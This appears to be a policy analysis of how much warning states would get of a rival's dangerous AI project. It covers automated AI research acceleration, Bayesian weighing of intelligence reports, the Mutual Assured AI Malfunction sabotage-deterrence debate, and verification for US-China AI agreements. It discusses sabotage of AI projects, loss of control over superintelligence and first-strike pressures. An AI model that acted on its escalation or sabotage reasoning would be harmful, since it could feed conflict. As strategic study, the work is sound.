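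The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the middle term is its rise of about 6.5 points each time methods become 2.7 times as efficient. Acceleration sustains itself if the loop strength is above 1. They calculate that this requires each index point to raise research productivity by at least 15%, which implies a return to research of about 1. From engineers' reported gains, they estimate that each point raises productivity by about 9%, so the loop strength is 0.09 × 6.5 × 1, or roughly 0.6.

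Results from last spring also suggested that AI agents were contributing little on their own. In one METR experiment, six models tried to improve a program that trains a small language model. People had already made the program 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and the AI agents added only small gains, according to The Decoder. These tests used older models than those METR examined in the autumn. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a widespread view that AI agents contribute to frontier research but find only the easiest improvements.

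The two sets of findings are compatible. AI can double the pace of research while the developer still needs more staff and chips every year to keep up that pace. METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. But Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, and two of them wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

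For a state that relies on warning, even a one-time doubling matters because it halves the time left. No comparable assessment of a Chinese developer appears to be public, so the scenario's detection date is based on Anthropic, whose acceleration began around October 2025. Anthropic's June article came eight months after the acceleration began, and METR's report came 13 months after it began. A secretive rival would probably not publish either kind of document.

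### What the warning is enough for

Each cell in the table gives the warning time minus the total response time, first for the quickest response and then for the slowest. For export controls, the new-site column assumes that the rival still has to import chips for the site, while the other two columns assume that it already has what it needs.

| Usable warning, in months | New site (24 months' warning) | Better methods (3) | Automated research (4) | What decides the sign |
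|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | +22 to +6 | −14 to −51 | −13 to −50 | Whether the rival still needs imported chips |
| Own programme | +20 to −25 | −1 to −46 | 0 to −45 | Whether chips can be moved from other work |
| Securing weights | +17 to −18 | −4 to −39 | −3 to −38 | How much protection already exists |
| Hardening networks | +22 to −22 | +1 to −43 | +2 to −42 | Whether quick repairs are enough |
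| Covert sabotage | +11 to −30 | −10 to −51 | −9 to −50 | Whether access to the target already exists |
| Military strike | +22 to +10 | +1 to −11 | +2 to −10 | Whether plans already exist |
| Negotiation | +13 to −17 | −8 to −38 | −7 to −37 | Whether talks are already under way |

If the rival needs a new site, a quick state can carry out every measure in time. If the rival needs only better methods or automated research, just two measures can be carried out in time, with only a month or two to spare. A measure carried out in time may still fail. Bombing one data centre achieves little if the rival can train or run the model at another, and securing the state's own model weights doesn't slow the rival's own research.

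In the new-site scenario, the result depends most on when analysts recognise the building. If they wait for the cooling equipment and recognise the building only two months before it opens, the warning time falls from 24 months to eight. Even the quickest sabotage would then be five months late, and the quickest negotiation three months late. The effect of export controls also depends on where the chips come from. In December 2025, IFP noted that Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the end of 2027, so a site built before then would be weaker without imports. Export controls would have little effect on a site like the one DeepSeek plans to fill with Huawei chips.

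When the rival advances through better methods, whether warning time exceeds response time depends on leaders' willingness to act on a trend. Analysts know in month 0 that the rival's chips can handle a tenth of the required run. If leaders treated that as the warning, they would have 12 months instead of three, or 25 if methods improved only threefold a year. Twelve months would be enough for the quickest version of every measure except sabotage and export controls. But leaders would be acting before anyone had evidence that the rival was working on such a model.

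The automated-research result depends on the size of the speed-up. At METR's lower limit of 1.3 times, the dangerous model would arrive in month 18, giving outsiders about ten months' warning. That is enough time for the quickest way of securing weights but not quite enough for the quickest negotiation. At the upper limit of three times, the model would arrive in month 8, just as outsiders learned of the acceleration. If outsiders took 13 months to find out, as with METR's report, even a doubling of speed would mean the model arrived a month before they knew.

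### Government studies and model progress

METR regularly measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of these data, found that this length had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At tenfold a year, it doubles every 110 days, so by the end of a 120-day study like the Super Intelligence Force's, the best models would handle tasks about 2.1 times as long as at the start. The analysis forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. At the pre-2024 rate, they would handle tasks 1.4 times as long by the end of the study.

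Even assessors inside a company have trouble keeping up. During METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company finished training at least one more model.

The June executive order is meant to gain time for officials by asking American developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Task length would grow by only about a fifth in 30 days. But the arrangement is voluntary, and no Chinese developer has reason to take part.

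Politics can delay a decision even when the text is ready. Lennett recounts that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for a nearly identical order in late May, then cancelled it after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. That delay was short. Export policy has reversed just as quickly. In November 2025 the administration refused to let Nvidia sell a version of its Blackwell chips to China, and a month later it approved the older H200.

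### Starting before the evidence is clear

The latest safe date for starting a measure is the danger date minus the response time. In the new-site scenario, the slowest way of securing weights takes 42 months and the model becomes dangerous in month 30, so the work has to begin a year before the rival breaks ground, when there is no construction for a satellite to detect. A state that wants the slow measures has to start them on more general evidence, such as the rival's stock of chips or the trend in its models.

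Standing preparation means doing the slow part of a response in advance, so that only the quick part remains. Officials can draft export rules before they need them, companies can protect their model weights, and the two governments can get their incident channel working. The United States was able to strike Fordow nine days after Israel's campaign began because it had prepared for about 16 years. Military specialists began studying the site in 2009, concluded that the United States had no bomb able to destroy it, and worked with industry to develop one.

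Leaders can decide faster if they settle beforehand what they will do when a stated event, or trigger, occurs. Anthropic's safety policy includes such a trigger. According to Cotra, it is reached when capabilities improve twice as fast as the quickest sustained rate before AI contributed much to progress, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to be monitoring all AI development inside the company and to have made its models harder to steal.

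Anthropic's experience also shows how hard it can be to apply a trigger. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values on both sides of the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. These assessments differ even though Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. A government would rarely know the pace of research inside a Chinese laboratory, so it could not base a trigger on that. It would need something visible from outside, such as a large chip delivery, new cooling equipment at a known site, or a released model's score on a private test.

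One good reason not to act early is that early measures cost money even if the danger never comes. A strict export control, for example, would end Nvidia's licensed sales to China. IFP thinks the benefit is worth the cost, because it estimated that unlimited H200 exports could cut the American advantage over China in AI compute produced in 2026 from at least 21 times to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Another reason is that strict security slows a developer's own researchers, who may then lose some of the lead they are protecting.

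Preparation can also provoke the rival. If Chinese leaders saw the United States tighten controls, move chips into research and rehearse sabotage, they could conclude that an attack or a decisive American advance was coming. They might then speed up their own work, which would bring the danger date closer.

Intelligence errors make both problems worse. In the late 1950s, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, they cut their estimate of the current force to 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was about four. President Kennedy had already expanded the American missile programme that spring, and the Soviet Union built up its own forces during the 1960s.

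These objections apply much less to securing weights and hardening networks than to strikes or sabotage. The defensive measures protect against criminals as well as foreign states and damage nothing in the rival's country, and a company or agency can do most of the work without knowing exactly how far the rival has come. They can take more than three years to complete, longer than the warning in any of the three scenarios.

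## Acting on an uncertain warning

A government can harden its networks without knowing how far a rival's AI has advanced, but it needs to know much more before it sabotages or bombs anything. Its leaders are unlikely to have proof. They will have a few reports from sources of differing quality, and must judge from these how likely it is that the rival has a dangerous project and whether that is likely enough to justify acting.

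### Combining reports

Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a rival has a secret and dangerous AI project. This is their prior, the probability before new evidence arrives. One of their sources reports a project 80% of the time when there is one, and 10% of the time when there isn't. The source now reports a project. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

**Probability after a report = prior × detection rate ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)**

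0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

In a thousand situations like this one, fifty would involve a secret project, and the source would report 40 of them. It would also report a project in 95 of the 950 situations without one. Only 40 of its 135 reports, or about 30%, would be right, which is lower than many people expect from such a good source. The figure is low because situations without a project are so much more common.

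If a second, independent source with the same error rates also reports a project, the probability rises from 30% to about 77%. But analysts often can't tell whether two sources are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second source is only repeating the first. It would then confirm a true report 90% of the time and a false one 55% of the time, so its confirmation would raise the probability only to 41%.

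| Prior | One report | Two independent reports | Two reports, 50% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 12% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 41% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 77% |

Even a 10% chance of copying would lower the 77% to 65%. Most American agencies agreed about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002, but their agreement added little because they relied on the same evidence about aluminium tubes.

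The table also shows that two analysts can accept the same reports and still disagree. After two independent reports, an analyst who started with a 1% probability of a secret project would still think one unlikely, while an analyst who started at 20% would be almost sure. There is no good way to settle which starting estimate is right, because nobody has a list of past secret AI projects to count.

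The error rates are uncertain too. The American network that detected the first Soviet nuclear test had already produced 111 false alerts, so its operators knew roughly how often its alerts were wrong. A newly recruited source in an AI laboratory has no such record. If the false-alarm rate in the example were 20% instead of 10%, two independent reports would make the warning only 46% likely to be true.

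Analysts also have to count reports that find nothing. If the second source had looked for the project and found no sign of it, the probability would fall from 30% to 9%.

### How likely is likely enough

The probability at which a state should act depends on the harm each error would do:

**Threshold = harm of a needless response ÷ (harm of a needless response + harm that a justified response prevents)**

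The table uses invented units of harm, and assumes that each measure would prevent the same amount if the project were real.

| Measure | Harm if there is no project | Harm prevented if there is one | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening networks | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Covert sabotage | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Military strike | 60 | 20 | 75% |

At a prior of 5%, hardening networks is barely worth doing before any report arrives. One report raises the probability to 30%, which isn't quite enough to justify sabotage. Two reports that may share a source raise it to 41%, which justifies sabotage but not a strike. A strike requires two independent reports. The thresholds rise if the measure might not work. If sabotage would prevent only half the harm, its threshold would be 50%.

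Leaders can also wait for more evidence, which could greatly raise or lower the probability. But waiting uses up warning time, and the rival may finish in the meantime.

The thresholds change most when leaders think a missed warning would be catastrophic. If they valued the harm prevented at 1,000 units instead of 20, the threshold for a military strike would fall from 75% to 6%. A single report could then be enough to justify a strike, even if it was probably false. Superintelligence is the technology most likely to make leaders think this way, because many people expect it to give its owner power over every other country.

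### The case for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can turn this fear into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's project before it can succeed, rather than retaliating afterwards, and the prospect of sabotage is meant to stop the rival from trying.

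The argument has five steps, and all but the first require someone to observe something.

| Premise | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|
| A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone | Nothing yet, since this is a forecast |
| Rivals will recognise the danger in time | How close the project is to superintelligence |
| Rivals can sabotage the project | Where its chips are and how to reach its networks |
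| Rivals will use sabotage rather than accept domination | Whether the project is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial service |
| Expecting this, the state will hold back | The rivals' readiness to act and, for the rivals, whether it has really held back |

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the United States and China are already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities, let each other see more of what happens inside them, and agree on escalation ladders that run from mild sabotage to severe attacks.

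In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney tests the claim about the present by asking whether China would stop the United States. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had artificial superintelligence (ASI). If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage that set American AI back by at least six months. If it did so, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

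These are one researcher's judgements. Raising each by ten points would change the result to 39%, and lowering each by ten would change it to 15%. Some of Delaney's doubts concern what Chinese leaders believe. He thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might also expect to copy any American advance quickly, which would leave them no reason to attack.

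### Whether rivals can see enough

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raises four objections to MAIM, all about observation. A month later the magazine, which Hendrycks edits, published his and Khoja's reply to several critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would create the same danger if nobody had proposed MAIM.

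They are right that dropping MAIM would not make a Chinese laboratory easier to see into. But poor visibility does more harm when states respond to warnings with sabotage than when they repair their software, so each of Arnold's objections still needs an answer.

Arnold thinks MAIM relies too much on chips, compute and data centres as signs of progress. He imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking it for a surge towards superintelligence. They could also miss a new model design that needs few chips. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports his objection, because the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in compute. In 2024, even Schmidt both overestimated and underestimated China's lag. Hendrycks and Khoja don't suggest better signs for outsiders to watch, so the objection stands.

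The dispute about speed is more evenly balanced. Arnold fears that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give fully automated AI research months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. But rivals would have that long only if they learned of the research at the start. If they took a year to find out, as the public did with Anthropic's acceleration, they could miss the whole process. The reply therefore works only for a state that already has spies or intruders in place and has prepared its sabotage.

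Arnold's objection about the number of developers is weaker for now. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many of them spread over several sites, and doubts that any intelligence service can follow them all. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. A service could therefore concentrate on the few developers with that much hardware. Arnold's objection will become stronger as better methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model requires. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that AI-assisted verification would solve this problem in the far future, but Arnold replies that the danger may arrive before such tools are ready.

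His last objection is that spying can cause a crisis, because the victim can't easily tell whether a spy is watching or stealing. Each side also has a reason to plant false information that makes it look less advanced, to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake, so MAIM would hardly increase the spying.

That may be right about the amount of spying, but under MAIM states also have reason to limit their defences against it. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should not pursue the highest of RAND's five security levels, so that rivals can see in. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights kept from terrorists. Protection at RAND's third level would stop criminals but let capable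 states in, and those states could then copy the weights as well as monitor the project.

### Red lines nobody can see

Deterrence also requires some idea of what would trigger an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds MAIM weakest on the three that concern red lines. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the red line, and the state threatening the attack must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

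Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing AI research with no people involved. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no room for error, because a state would be reacting at the last possible moment. Developers could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more each month without taking a step big enough to justify an attack. An earlier line based on capabilities would also be hard to apply, because developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and models often improve after training.

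Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. If a rival misunderstood, it would learn from mild sabotage that it had gone too far.

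This answers the complaint about vagueness but not the one about monitoring. Outsiders may notice nothing when AIs take over a laboratory's research, whereas everyone would know if a cyberattack brought down the American power grid. Even inside Anthropic, people who had seen the data disagreed about whether the company had crossed its own threshold for acceleration. A foreign government that sent a warning through mild sabotage would have to make the same kind of judgment with much less information.

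Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could get that information by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat applies only if the rival crosses a line, and nobody can see whether it has until the inspectors are in. Threatening something else, such as ordinary industry, would avoid this problem but be far more dangerous. MIRI's alternative is to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of them, which outsiders could monitor far better. But that would mean stopping advanced AI, including the useful kinds, and neither government has shown any interest in doing so.

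### Whether the threat would deter

A state that could clearly see a rival's AI progress might still fail to deter it. MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than cause delay. Engineers track a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to a saved copy of the model. MIRI says Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The MIRI author has also watched war games about AI in which the United States and China kept sabotaging each other, and both kept making progress. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

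Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raise a different problem in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses what sabotage would have taken. Suppose the project has a 20% chance of surviving an attack. The state would lose that chance by stopping, so continuing is the better choice unless the attack does the state other harm.

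Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to continue, because the rival would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow it down, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored milder sabotage. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but a weaker defence of MAIM as deterrence, because the rival has not been deterred. RAND's objection would be much weaker only if holding back brought some benefit, such as a guarantee that the other side was holding back too, which would require monitoring by agreement.

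The RAND researchers also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence, because they see the pursuit of total dominance as the real aggression. Who is right in a particular case depends on whether the project was a bid for dominance, and the state making the threat might be wrong about that.

### The pressure to strike first

When both sides are watching each other, each also has to consider what the other might conclude. Arnold describes the reasoning: if they think we are close to superintelligence, they will attack, and if they attack, we lose, so we have to attack first. Each side knows the other can reason the same way.

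The earlier example shows how this lowers the threshold. A strike did 60 units of harm if there was no project and prevented 20 if there was one. Now suppose that waiting also exposes the state to an attack that striking first would prevent. This is a reason to strike whether or not the rival has a secret project:

**Threshold = (60 − expected harm from being attacked first) ÷ 80**

With no fear of attack, the threshold is 75%, as before. The threshold falls to 50% if the expected harm is 20 units, and to 25% if it is 40 units, so that a single report would be enough. The spiral starts when the rival realises this. The rival now has more reason to expect an attack, so its own threshold falls, which gives the first state more to fear. This can happen even if neither side wants a war or has a secret project.

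Arnold's version of the argument assumes that striking first would protect the attacker. A nuclear first strike might, because it could destroy the missiles the enemy would have used. Bombing a data centre leaves the rival's missiles and hackers untouched, so the rival could still hit back at the attacker's own data centres. Striking first may therefore prevent little expected harm, and the threshold may stay near 75%.

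A better reason to hurry is that the chance to act may not last. A state with superintelligence might be able to defend its data centres or disarm its rivals, and leaders who expected this would prefer to act before then. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s for a similar reason. The United States never did so, and its analysts were wrong about when China would be ready. A state without a strong AI programme may feel the most pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

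They accept that poor visibility could lead states to attack early or by mistake. They expect escalation ladders, talks and shared monitoring to reduce this danger. Arnold would also have states watch more signs of progress and set clear thresholds for action. Most of these measures require the rival's cooperation.

### Monitoring by agreement

If the two countries agreed to restrain their AI projects, each would need to know that the other was complying. Delaney argues that without this confidence each would be tempted to break the agreement first. Several kinds of monitoring could help, and some require nothing from the rival.

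| Measure | What it could show | What it would miss | Rival's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, trade records, tests of released models, spying | Large sites, chip sales, public capability, some plans | Small sites and most unreleased models | Not needed |
| Location checks in exported chips | Whether chips have left the permitted country | Older chips and those the rival makes itself | Not needed if the seller's government requires them |
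| Declared sites | Which data centres to watch | Anything the rival doesn't declare | Needed |
| Chip registers | How many chips are missing | Where the missing chips are | Needed |
| Inspections | What is inside a particular building | Other buildings | Needed |
| Workload checks | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Work on undeclared chips | Needed |
| Whistleblower channels | Hidden projects and intentions | Whatever staff don't know or dare not report | Not strictly needed, but safer with legal protection |

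A list of declared sites makes the search easier. If satellites find a large data centre that isn't on the list, the rival has to explain it, whereas today an unfamiliar data centre proves nothing. A chip register would do the same for hardware, but it would have to be very accurate. If China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents and a register accounted for 99% of them, the missing 28,000 could still fill a site nearly three times as large as the smallest that analysts can expect to recognise from space.

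Inspections could settle a suspicion that more reports would leave open. Suppose one report has raised the probability of a secret project to 30%, and inspectors would find a real project 95% of the time and wrongly report one 2% of the time when none exists. The probability falls to 2% if they find nothing and rises to 95% if they report a project. But this assumes they visit the right place. If there is only a 50% chance that a real project would be at the site they inspect, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 18%.

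Workload checks go further by showing what the chips are doing. In one approach, an attached device keeps a sealed record of the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen parts of the recorded work on a computer both sides trust and compare the results. If 5% of the work were undeclared, checking 60 random parts would catch at least one violation about 95% of the time. If only 1% were undeclared, it would take about 300 checks for the same chance of detection. The record would have to be complete and hard to fake, and the check would have to protect the developer's secrets, since no company would hand its model to a rival state's inspectors.

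*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines measures like these into six layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would catch it 95% of the time. If one corrupt official could disable three of them, the figure would drop to 78%. Baker and colleagues think the approach could eventually work for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, but much of the technology does not yet exist or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

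The layers that rely on people matter most when a project has no registered hardware. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it. But a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners would take an enormous risk, and an American might lose their career or go to prison. An agreement could oblige both governments to protect people who report violations, although neither could easily check that the other was doing so.

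Rules about research would be much harder to verify than rules about large training runs. A new method can start as an experiment on a few chips, and the insight behind it may exist only in a conversation. Automated research is also hard to verify because an AI that writes software for customers and one that writes software for its own successor use the same chips in much the same way. MIRI points out that permitted work of this kind is a short step from a decisive advantage. Workload checks could help if inspectors were allowed to see what the software was for, but that is what developers most want to keep secret.

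### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. The talks achieved little. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that, after a two-year break, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue.

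They made it more definite during Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House used almost the same words but promised the exchange "by November", and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to refer to the leaders' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

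Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and AI was on the agenda. If that counts as the exchange, it took place on time. By 21 November neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

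The most specific result concerns the military. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This bears on the pressure to strike first, because Arnold worries that a state might set up its sabotage to start automatically when certain signs appear. The Shenzhen understanding would rule that out for a major attack. It might not cover a covert cyberattack, which either side could decline to call a major operation. Outsiders also can't see whether a person made a decision or only approved what the software recommended.

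None of the published terms mention declared sites, chip registers, inspections or workload checks. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared methods would make it easier to compare the two countries' published scores, but they wouldn't give either country access to the other's unreleased models. The incident channel could help a government ask about a suspicious event before reacting to it, but that is still some way off. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

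China would probably want relief from export controls in return for a broader agreement. It wanted this in 2024, and has more reason to want it after the American rule of 16 November on chips in foreign data centres. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety commitments. If it refuses, American negotiators will need something else to offer in return for inspections, and access to American data centres is the obvious alternative. Trump has shown little sign of wanting to go that far. In September he said he was reluctant to add any new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
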